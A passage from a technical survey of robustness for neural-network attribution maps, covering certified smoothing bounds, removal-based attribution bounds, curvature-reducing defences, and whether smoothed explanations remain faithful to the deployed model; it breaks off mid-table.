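*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages an attribution map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the input. If an attacker moves the input slightly, the old and new balls overlap, so the two averages share most of their points. Let $V$ be the volume of one ball, $V_U$ the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two, and $M$ the greatest possible length of a map before averaging. The smoothed map $\bar h$ can change by at most $a=MV_U/V$.

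From this limit, Wang and Kong derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They put the worst case at a change perpendicular to the original map, which gives

$$\cos\ge\frac{\|\bar h\|}{\sqrt{\|\bar h\|^2+a^2}}.$$

But a change of the same length can turn the map further if it also shortens the map. Take the map $(1,0)$ and a change of length 0.6. The formula guarantees a similarity of 0.86, but adding $(-0.36,0.48)$ gives $(0.64,0.48)$, whose similarity to the original is 0.80. The correct bound is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|\bar h\|^2}$, and if $a$ is larger than $\|\bar h\|$, there is no guarantee.

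The correction removes most of the published guarantees. It lowers a stated similarity of 0.9 to 0.87 and one of 0.8 to 0.66, and it leaves no useful guarantee when the stated similarity is below 0.71. The average bounds that Wang and Kong report for fixed attack sizes on MNIST and ImageNet are below that threshold, between 0.17 and 0.64.

The difficulty arises because balls in many dimensions hardly overlap unless their centres are very close together. For ImageNet, a ball of radius 3.5 corresponds to noise of only about 0.009 per pixel value, and shifting the ball by 0.5 leaves almost no overlap with the original. The two smoothed maps are then averages over separate sets of inputs, so they could be exact opposites. Wang and Kong still report a guaranteed similarity of 0.30 for this case. None of their 200,000 attacked MNIST images per setting violated the stated bounds, but this shows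 only that those attacks didn't find the worst case.

They used 100,000 samples for each certificate and report that each ImageNet image took about 15 seconds. They also attacked the smoothed maps directly on CIFAR-10, a test that doesn't depend on the theorem. For an ordinary network, smoothing raised the top-K overlap of raw gradients from 34% to 39%, and that of Integrated Gradients from 47% to 53%. For two of the three networks they had trained for robustness, smoothing lowered the overlap by about three or four percentage points.

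### Bounds for methods that remove features

LIME, occlusion, RISE and Shapley values all compare a model's outputs with some features present and others removed. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies how stable these methods are without adding noise. It assumes that the model is Lipschitz with constant $L$.

If we replace the removed features with fixed values, or with values drawn independently of the remaining features, the output for any subset of features is still Lipschitz with the same constant $L$. An occlusion score is the difference between two such outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\rho$ when the input moves by $\rho$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such differences, so the same bound applies. The vector of all $d$ scores therefore changes by at most $2L\rho\sqrt d$ in Euclidean norm. For RISE, which averages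 outputs rather than differences, the bound is half as large.

Some methods instead draw the removed values from the data distribution given the remaining features. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but the replacement values then depend on the remaining features. Lin and colleagues show that this can raise the constant from $L$ to $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the conditional distribution changes. For two standardised Gaussian features, $M$ is 0 if they are independent and about 5 if their correlation is 0.99. With outputs between −1 and 1, a correlation of 0.99 therefore adds about 10 to the constant. Neighbouring pixels are often highly correlated, so this more realistic way of removing them may have a much weaker guarantee.

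These bounds need no extra samples and apply to the deployed model rather than a smoothed one. But they require a value for $L$ and, like the bounds on gradient maps, don't guarantee the ranking of features with similar scores.

Lin and colleagues also consider changes to the model instead of the input. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\eta$, their occlusion scores and Shapley values differ by at most $2\eta$. With fixed or independently drawn replacements, the models must agree this closely on all inputs, including unrealistic ones, whereas with conditional replacements they need to agree only on realistic data. This explains how someone can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME or SHAP by changing only its behavior on the unrealistic inputs that those methods create.

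### Finding the features an attacker changed

The certificates so far assume an attacker who wants to change the explanation but keep the prediction. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) instead considers an attacker who changes the prediction and wants the explanation to hide how. For example, someone might replace three words of a review so that a classifier reads it as positive, while the explanation gives those words low scores.

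Their guarantee applies to random subspace classifiers, which show a base model many random subsets of the features and take a majority vote. A text classifier of this kind might mask 80% of the words each time. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the base model votes for the winning class when that word is visible:

$$\text{score of word }i=\frac1d\,\Pr(\text{vote for the winning class}\mid\text{word }i\text{ is visible}).$$

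An attacker who changes a word can affect only the votes in which it is visible. In a text of 100 words with 20 visible at a time, changing one word can affect at most 20% of the votes, and changing three can affect at most 49%. To overturn a clear majority, the attacker must therefore use the altered words to win many votes for the new class, which raises those words' scores. Wang and Jia use this to calculate how many altered words must appear among the highest-scored words whenever the prediction changes. The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of altered words but not on how much each one changes. It gets weaker as the attacker alters more words and stronger as the explanation lists more words.

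The explanation and certificate add less than half a second because they reuse votes the classifier has already collected. Most of the computation is in the classifier itself, for which Wang and Jia used 10,000 subsets per text in the certification tests. In a separate test on film reviews that an attacker had altered, deleting the 10% of words with the highest EnsembleSHAP scores changed the prediction 98% of the time, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values. This comparison gives EnsembleSHAP an advantage, because the Shapley values explained the base model. Computing them for the full ensemble would have required too much computation.

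## Defences that reduce curvature

Sharp curvature makes attribution maps easy to manipulate. We can remove much of it from the function we differentiate without changing the model, or we can train a model that has less curvature. Both options usually require far less computation than a certificate, but neither gives a useful guarantee, so most of the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### β-smoothing and SmoothGrad on one neuron

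Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a defence called β-smoothing in the same 2019 paper that introduced the attack with a chosen target map. It replaces every ReLU with a softplus of low sharpness β when computing the explanation, while the prediction still comes from the original network. They found that a β of about 1 works well. The method needs no retraining and takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

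Their Theorem 2 relates the two methods for a single neuron, $f(x)=\max(0,w\cdot x)$. The neuron's gradient is $w$ at every noisy copy where $w\cdot(x+\epsilon)$ is positive and 0 at the others. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the average gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]=w\,\Pr(w\cdot\epsilon<w\cdot x).$$

With Gaussian noise, $w\cdot\epsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the probability is $\Phi\big(w\cdot x/(\sigma\|w\|)\big)$.

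The slope of the softplus is also a probability. Differentiating the softplus gives

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta'(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}},$$

which is the probability that a logistic random variable falls below $z$. The logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, and $1/\beta$ sets its width. Suppose that the noise along the direction of $w$ is logistic with width $1/\beta$. Multiplying by $\|w\|$ stretches the width to $\|w\|/\beta$, so the average gradient becomes

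$$\frac{w}{1+e^{-(\beta/\|w\|)\,w\cdot x}}=\nabla\operatorname{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x).$$

This is Theorem 2. For one neuron, averaging gradients over logistic noise is the same as replacing the ReLU with a softplus.

To compare this with ordinary SmoothGrad, Dombrowski and colleagues approximate the logistic noise by a Gaussian with

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\ln2}{\beta}\approx\frac{1.74}{\beta}.$$

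With $\sigma=1$, the Gaussian-smoothed ReLU and a softplus with $\beta=1.74$ have the same height at the kink, and their slopes never differ by more than 0.014. At $x=0.5$, SmoothGrad gives a slope of 0.69 for the single ReLU, and the softplus has a slope of 0.70.

The proof contains a small mistake. It draws logistic noise independently for each pixel and then treats the component along $w$ as logistic too. This holds for Gaussian noise but not for logistic noise, so the equality is exact only if $w$ has a single nonzero entry. When many pixels have similar weights, their combined noise is close to Gaussian, so the comparison with SmoothGrad still holds approximately.

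### Why deep networks differ

In a deep network, a single β doesn't correspond to a single noise level for all neurons. With $\beta=1$, a first-layer neuron whose weight vector has length 0.5 is smoothed as much as it would be by input noise with $\sigma=3.5$. If the weight vector has length 5, the matching $\sigma$ is 0.35.

The differences also build up from layer to layer. Suppose we apply a ReLU $k$ times in a row. The repeats have no effect, because the output of the first ReLU is never negative, and the function is still $\max(0,x)$. SmoothGrad therefore gives a slope of 0.5 at $x=0$, whatever $k$ is. If we replace each ReLU with a softplus, the function becomes

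$$\frac1\beta\ln\big(k+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

whose slope at zero is $1/(k+1)$. With ten layers the slope is 0.09, and this is true for every β. The output shifts as well. At $x=0$ the original network returns 0, while the softplus version with $\beta=1$ returns $\ln 11\approx2.4$.

SmoothGrad averages the whole network over noise added to its input, while β-smoothing smooths each neuron separately and passes the altered output to the next layer. β-smoothing also leaves other kinks in place, such as those from VGG-16's max-pooling layers. These layers pick the largest of several values, so the gradient jumps when a different value becomes the largest.

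Dombrowski and colleagues state that their theorem covers only one layer. For deeper networks they rely on the observation that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing give visually similar maps, both much less noisy than the raw gradient. However, SmoothGrad's guaranteed bound of $0.80B/\sigma$ depends on the number of layers only through $B$, the greatest length of the base model's gradient, whereas the bound for β-smoothing contains products of all the layers' weight norms.

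### Attacks on the smoothed explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested β-smoothing on images altered to manipulate the unsmoothed explanation. As they lowered β, the explanation map stopped resembling the attacker's target and came to resemble the original image's map. This worked for all six attribution methods they studied. Raising SmoothGrad's noise level had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can optimise against the smoothed map instead. An experiment with 100 such attacks compared raw gradients, SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies, and β-smoothing with $\beta=0.8$, and the comparison was repeated for LRP. The smoothed maps stayed further from the target map than the unsmoothed ones, even though the changes to the images were usually as large or larger. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing were about equally robust, so β-smoothing's advantage was that it needed less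 computation.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the attacks were not equally thorough. Five of the six attacks on β-smoothed methods took at most 500 steps, whereas five of the six on unsmoothed methods took 1,500. Attacks on a smoother function may need fewer steps, but the experiment doesn't show what a longer search would have achieved. Each attack also tried to produce one chosen target map, and a map that resists this may still be easy to change in some other way.

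Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found a more serious weakness in methods that smooth either the explanation or the model's decision surface. They concluded that these methods protect mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. Combining additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the smoothed explanations. The smoothed maps also varied in quality, and in some settings they were worse than raw gradients.

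This is consistent with the 2019 result, which concerned small additive perturbations. It shows that a non-additive change can look small to a person without being small in Euclidean distance. For example, moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel in a 224 × 224 colour image changes 672 values by the full range, a distance of about 26. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels is a distance of only about 12. A limit on how far the map changes per unit of distance therefore allows the map to change much more when the edge moves, although a viewer would hardly notice the move.

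### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues considered changing the model itself. They started from a bound on the Hessian of a fully connected network. The bound depends on the weight norms of all the layers and on the largest slope and second derivative of the activation function, which suggests three ways to make the Hessian smaller.

The first is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It amounts to adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

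$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\frac\lambda2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

Another is to train with softplus activations from the start. The second derivative of a softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so a lower β gives a lower bound if the weights stay the same size. That condition is essential, because

$$\operatorname{softplus}_{10}(z)=\tfrac1{10}\operatorname{softplus}_1(10z).$$

A network with $\beta=1$ can reproduce one with $\beta=10$ exactly, by multiplying its first-layer weights by 10, dividing its last-layer weights by 10 and adjusting the biases. Training could in principle cancel the smoothing this way. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it didn't, since networks they trained with different values of $\beta$ had similar weight norms.

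The most direct approach penalises the Hessian:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_{x}\|\nabla^2f(x)\|_F^2,$$

where the sum runs over the training images and $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Computing the whole Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Instead, they draw a vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers and use

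$$\|\nabla^2f\|_F^2=\mathbb E\,\|\nabla^2f\,v\|^2.$$

The product $\nabla^2f\,v$ is the gradient of the single number $v\cdot\nabla f$, so one estimate takes two backward passes. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors average out over a batch of images.

The CIFAR-10 test with 2.5% noise also compared small convolutional networks trained in different ways. The table gives the correlation between their gradient maps with and without the noise.

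| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no defence | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay $\lambda=0.0005$ | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, weight decay $\lambda=0.005$ | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$, Hessian penalty $\zeta=10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$, Hessian penalty $\zeta=10^{-2}$ | 80.1% | 0.94 |

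A moderate Hessian penalty made the maps far more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Stronger settings reduced accuracy, and a network with $\beta=0.5$ and a weight decay of 0.01 reached only 72%.

However, the networks were not tested against deliberate attacks on their explanations. Testing with random noise favours the Hessian penalty, because the average squared change in the gradient after a small random step is $\sigma^2\|\nabla^2f\|_F^2$, a constant times the penalised quantity. An attacker would instead choose the direction that changes the gradient most. Suppose one Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, and another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 10, so random noise changes the gradient equally on average, but an attacker can change it ten times as fast in the first.

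*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore penalises the largest eigenvalue. The method, smooth surface regularisation, minimises

$$\mathcal L_0(x)+\lambda\,\xi_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\mathcal L_0(x)\big),$$

where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's input Hessian, which has to be approximated in practice. For networks that are already trained, Wang and colleagues offer an alternative that averages gradients over uniform instead of Gaussian noise around the input.

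The Hessian of the loss is easier to use with ReLU networks than the Hessian of a class score, but a penalty computed inside a linear region doesn't measure how much the gradients of the scores jump at the region's borders. Inside the region, the class scores have no curvature, so the loss curves only because of the softmax.

### Scale and direction

A smaller Hessian doesn't always make the map more stable. Multiplying a model's class scores by 0.1 leaves every decision the same but makes the gradient and the Hessian ten times smaller. The Hessian penalty falls by a factor of 100, but the gradient still points in the same direction at every input, so an attacker can change the map's direction as easily as before.

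The quantity that matters for the direction is the ratio of the Hessian to the gradient's length, which also appears in the formula for the principal curvatures. Rescaling cancels out of it. Training for low curvature in this relative sense would use a penalty such as

$$\mathcal L_0+\lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla^2f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

A network can reduce an ordinary Hessian penalty partly by shrinking its scores, although the classification loss counteracts this because smaller scores make correct predictions less confident. Shrinking can't fully explain the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The penalty with $\zeta=10^{-5}$ lowered the Hessian norm from 504 to 8.5, but it also raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84, and correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

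If users care mainly about which features rank highest, training can target the ranking directly. Let $g_i$ be the gradient's entry for feature $i$. The gap $|g_i|-|g_j|$ changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\nabla^2f\|$ per unit of distance, so two features keep their order for a distance of at least

$$\frac{|g_i|-|g_j|}{\sqrt2\,H^*},$$

where $H^*$ is the largest Hessian norm nearby. A ranking-based objective can increase this distance by rewarding gaps between the top $K$ features $T$ and the rest, while penalising the Hessian:

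$$\mathcal L_0-\lambda_1\sum_{i\in T,\;j\notin T}\big(|g_i|-|g_j|\big)+\lambda_2\|\nabla^2f\|.$$

It needs both terms, because multiplying the scores by 10 makes every gap and the Hessian ten times larger, so the distance stays the same.

### Larger learning rates

All of these penalties add computation to every training step. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that a larger learning rate can have a similar effect without this extra computation.

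Their argument starts with how gradient descent behaves near a minimum. For a loss of $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$, with one weight $\theta$ and curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. The weight gets closer to the minimum only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. If $\lambda>2/\eta$, it overshoots by more each time. Training can therefore settle at a minimum with a curvature of up to 200 when the learning rate is 0.01, but only up to 20 when it is 0.1. Researchers call this boundary the edge of stability, and training close to it favours flat minima.

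This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attribution maps depend on the input. The first layer connects the two. It computes $a=Wx$, and if $g$ is the gradient of a class score $z$ with respect to $a$, then

$$\nabla_Wz=g\,x^\top,\qquad\nabla_xz=W^\top g.$$

The weight gradient has norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the input gradient has norm at most $\|W\|\,\|g\|$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla_xz\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_Wz\|.$$

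A similar inequality that includes every layer gives an upper bound, proportional to $1/\eta$, on the squared input gradient. Under a standard approximation for squared-error loss, this squared gradient is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, so a larger learning rate $\eta$ lowers the bound on input curvature.

Proposition 1 of the paper makes the stronger claim that the expected eigenvalue itself falls, but the proof doesn't establish this. The proof expresses each eigenvalue as its upper bound minus some slack and relies on a larger learning rate reducing the slack. But for a given bound, less slack means a larger eigenvalue. If the bound falls from 10 to 5 while the slack falls from 9 to 1, the eigenvalue rises from 1 to 4. The bound also concerns the gradient's length, which can shrink without changing how fast the gradient's direction turns. The claim about attribution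 maps therefore depends on the experiments.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on the ten-class dataset Imagenette. They stopped training at matching levels of training loss and attacked the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted class. Sensitivity is the distance between the maps before and after the attack, each scaled to length 1, so 0 means no change in direction and 2 means a complete reversal.

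| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Softplus throughout training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
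| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to do well even after a small worst-case change to its weights.

On ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduced the typical change from about 36 degrees to 6, while improving accuracy and requiring no extra computation per step. The explicit penalty worked about as well but made training roughly four times slower. Five other gradient-based attribution methods also became less sensitive. For example, the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

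A single large learning rate made training the vision transformer unstable, so the team used a rate near the edge of stability for most of the network and one a tenth as large for the final classification layer. Sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07, a much smaller improvement, because the baseline was already fairly stable.

The comparison has some limits. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the explicit penalty "curvature regularisation", but it penalises the squared length of the input gradient. The comparison left out the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues and the eigenvalue penalty of Wang and colleagues. The rival methods also ran at the baseline learning rate because several of them diverged at higher ones.

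The attack may also have been too weak. It took ten steps, while most of the 2019 attacks took 1,500. In a separate test with random perturbations, the ResNet-50 with the larger learning rate had a sensitivity of 0.15, higher than the 0.10 under attack. The worst perturbation is at least as damaging as a random one of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed more damaging ones.

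There is a plausible reason why it might have missed them. The gradient of the log-probability $\log p_c$ is

$$\nabla\log p_c=\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(\nabla z_c-\nabla z_k),$$

where $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the score and the probability of class $k$. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the gradients of the scores are constant, and the direction of this sum changes only as the rival classes' relative probabilities change. An attack that follows derivatives therefore misses the jumps at the region's borders, unless it replaces the ReLUs with softplus during the search, as the 2019 attacks did. Mehrpanah and colleagues count the absence of such a replacement as an advantage because it leaves the evaluated model unaltered.

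When softplus is swapped in after training, accuracy is 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and a sensitivity of 0.00 has no value in a model that can no longer classify. The example of repeated ReLUs suggests that accuracy may fall because every replacement shifts the outputs that the next layer receives. β-smoothing as proposed in 2019 uses the softplus network only for the explanation, so its users would keep the original 77% accuracy, but their explanation could come from a network that classifies no better than chance.

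### Why softmax attention maps don't benefit

Many users explain transformers with attention weights instead of gradients. A transformer splits an image into patches, and each attention layer computes a score $s_j$ for every patch and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The weights then serve as the attribution map. Their stability depends on how concentrated they are, which we can measure by their entropy, $-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one patch has all the weight.

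Larger learning rates tend to produce larger scores and therefore lower entropy. If the scores of two patches differ by 0.1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and a perturbation that reverses the difference barely changes them. If the scores are 50 times larger, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the same reversal moves nearly all the attention to the other patch. A larger learning rate stabilises the gradient map but can therefore make the attention map easier to attack.

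Mehrpanah and colleagues state this as a limit in Proposition 2. Raising the lower bound on an attention layer's entropy reduces how much an attack can change the attention weights. This limit describes the worst case, because the argument assumes the attacker can reach any set of weights with entropy above the bound, which a small perturbation usually can't do.

Stable attention weights may also contain little information. In the baseline transformer, the attention entropy averaged 5.3 in every reported layer. With 196 patches and one extra token, the maximum is $\ln197\approx5.28$, so the average attention was almost uniform. Such a map is hard to attack mainly because it gives every patch nearly the same weight.

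To test the role of softmax, the team removed the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1. With this unnormalised attention and GELU, a smooth activation function, larger learning rates did make attention maps more robust, but the benefit depended strongly on the activation function. The change also rules out reusing pretrained weights, and on STL-10, which has little training data, it widened the gap between training and test performance.

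### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training reduces a model's sensitivity to input changes and often concentrates attribution on fewer pixels. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training can also make attribution maps less stable relative to the model's outputs. They added Gaussian smoothing inside the network to counter this.

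Their smoothing block takes a feature map $A$, the grid of activations produced by an early layer, blurs each channel with a fixed Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A+\operatorname{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma A).$$

Unlike SmoothGrad, the block averages over neighbouring positions in one feature map. It also keeps the original $A$, so it removes fine detail only if the learned weights cancel some of it.

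Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block. They measured output stability by comparing changes in the map with changes in the class scores, and lower values mean greater stability. The results for raw gradients, averaged over 1,000 images per dataset, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
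| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered much of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still scored best on all three datasets, and the same was true for Integrated Gradients. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because adversarial training makes the class scores change less under perturbation, so the same change in the map counts as less stable.

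With smoothing, the maps stayed about as sparse as after adversarial training alone and became more stable under Gaussian noise on the input. Accuracy was a larger problem, falling on Imagenette from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with smoothing added. The adversarially trained network still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, so that experiment is weak evidence about networks that resist attacks.

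The paper's curvature analysis doesn't explain these results either. It uses a model of the form $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, like the example of Ghorbani and colleagues, and the features in such a model keep the same relative scores however sharply $H$ bends. In a separate study, 65 people rated the maps from adversarial training with smoothing as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings measure how convincing a map looks, which may have little to do with how accurately it describes the network.

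## Whether a smoothed explanation still describes the deployed model

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$, but the predictions people act on usually come from the base model $f$. For example, at $x=0$ the function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ has a raw gradient of 6, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ returns 1. If we raise the input by 0.001, the output rises by 0.006, as the raw gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.001. If we raise the input by 0.2, the output rises by 0.15, which is closer to SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.2 than to the raw gradient's 1.2.

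Whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful therefore depends on the size of the changes a user cares about and on how we measure faithfulness, which researchers have defined in several ways.

### Distance from the raw gradient

One approach counts every departure from the raw gradient as an error. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx,$$

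where $\tilde f$ is the function that a method really explains. For SmoothGrad, $\tilde f$ is $f_\sigma$. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

In practice they compared the average spatial frequency of the maps, which is higher for grainier maps. SmoothGrad lowered it by 27% for a convolutional ReLU network trained on Imagenette, but by only about 3% when they trained the network with a smooth activation. On ImageNet, the reduction was about 6% for a ResNet-50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer. This measure doesn't depend on where the scores are, so shifting a whole map sideways leaves it unchanged.

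*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) bounds the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient by $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\Lambda$ depends on the layers' weight norms. The bound grows with $\sigma$, but the distance itself need not, and for a linear model it is always zero. The bound also requires a gradient that changes at a limited rate, which rules out ReLU networks. For any $\sigma$, however small, a single ReLU has inputs just above zero where the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is about 0.5.

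In Ye and Farnia's experiments, the distance rose consistently with $\sigma$ for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But smoothing also made the maps more similar between two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 images. With 15% noise, the overlap of their 500 highest-scored pixels doubled from 0.061 to 0.122, where 1 would mean identical sets. Ye and Farnia note that this stability under a change of training data doesn't imply robustness to attacks.

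They conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network's mistake needs an explanation of that particular network, including its quirks. A scientist looking for patterns in the data wants results that would still hold if the network were trained again.

### What happens with a lot of noise

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity alone would, in the extreme case, lead to a constant explanation, the same for every image. SmoothGrad approaches this extreme as $\sigma$ grows, as a single ReLU shows:

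| Noise level $\sigma$ | Smoothed gradient at $x=0.5$ | Smoothed gradient at $x=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

The unit is on at one input and off at the other, but with enough noise the two explanations are nearly identical.

The same happens in any ReLU network. Far from the origin, the biases have little effect, and the gradient depends almost entirely on the direction of the input. As the noise grows, it almost entirely determines that direction, so every image's map approaches $\mathbb E[\nabla g(Z)]$, where $g$ is the network without its biases and $Z$ is standard normal noise. This limit is generally not zero, so after rescaling it would look like an ordinary heatmap, even though it contains no information about the image.

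Moderate noise can make a map both more stable and better at predicting the effect of a perturbation. In an experiment on MNIST, Yeh and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, while their infidelity, which measures the error in those predictions, first fell and then gradually rose.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. For a model that isn't robust, they prove that combining it with a kernel, as SmoothGrad does with a Gaussian, gives strictly more robust explanations. They argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Experiments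 with six explanation methods and four network backbones support the theory.

The theorem shows that more robustness doesn't always bring more faithfulness, but it doesn't imply that every increase in $\sigma$ makes the explanation less faithful. Smoothing leaves a linear model's gradient unchanged, and in the MNIST experiment a little smoothing improved both robustness and faithfulness.

### What the local average says about the base model

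One reply to the objection is that SmoothGrad does describe $f$, but over a wider region than the raw gradient. By the equivalence theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, the map is the slope of the best linear fit to the outputs of $f$ over noisy copies of the input, and that slope is a property of $f$. The extrapolation tests of Torop and colleagues support this reply.

We can also measure how good the best linear fit is. It accounts for a share

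$$R^2=\frac{\sigma^2\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}f(x+\epsilon)}$$

of the variance in the outputs. This is 1 for a linear model and two thirds for the wavy function with $\sigma=0.1$. If it were 0.05, the map would leave out nearly everything the network does over the noisy copies.

SmoothGrad's forward passes already compute the outputs, so estimating the variance takes almost no extra work. Sampling error biases the squared length of the average gradient in the numerator upward. To remove this bias, we can split the noisy copies into two halves, average the gradients in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages.

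A simpler check compares the outputs $f(x)$ and $f_\sigma(x)$. A large difference is a warning that the smoothed model behaves differently at this input, but the outputs can match even when the gradients differ. For example, the wavy function and its smoothed version both return 0 at $x=0$, where their gradients are 6 and 1.

The same problem occurred in practice with the weather model studied by Essafouri and colleagues, who explained its rainfall forecasts for Paris in terms of high-altitude wind. At noise levels below 0.4, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of mass of the gradient maps moved by an average of 10 to 15 km, or four to six grid points. When the model used its own forecasts to predict five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

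Deploying the smoothed model closes the gap between $f$ and $f_\sigma$. The prediction is then an average of outputs over noisy copies, and the explanation is an average of gradients. If both use the same 50 fixed noise vectors, the explanation is the exact gradient of the 50-copy average, with no sampling error. However, each prediction takes 50 forward passes, and accuracy usually drops. The two averages must also use the same output, which rules out systems that take a majority vote.

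### Retraining tests

Signed SmoothGrad did far worse than the squared variant in the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test was unfair to signed maps because it removed the highest-scoring pixels first and left those with strongly negative scores until last. These pixels can contain a lot of information about the object, and the retrained network learned to use it. Squared maps have no negative scores, so the test removed their influential pixels first, whatever the sign of the gradient.

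Cai and colleagues therefore reversed the test and retrained on only the highest-scored pixels. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. With a good map, accuracy should be low when only the lowest-scored pixels remain and high when only the highest-scored ones do.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Random choice | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-scored 10% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
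| MNIST | Highest-scored 10% | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest-scored 10% | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scored 10% | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% |
| STL-10 | Lowest-scored 10% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
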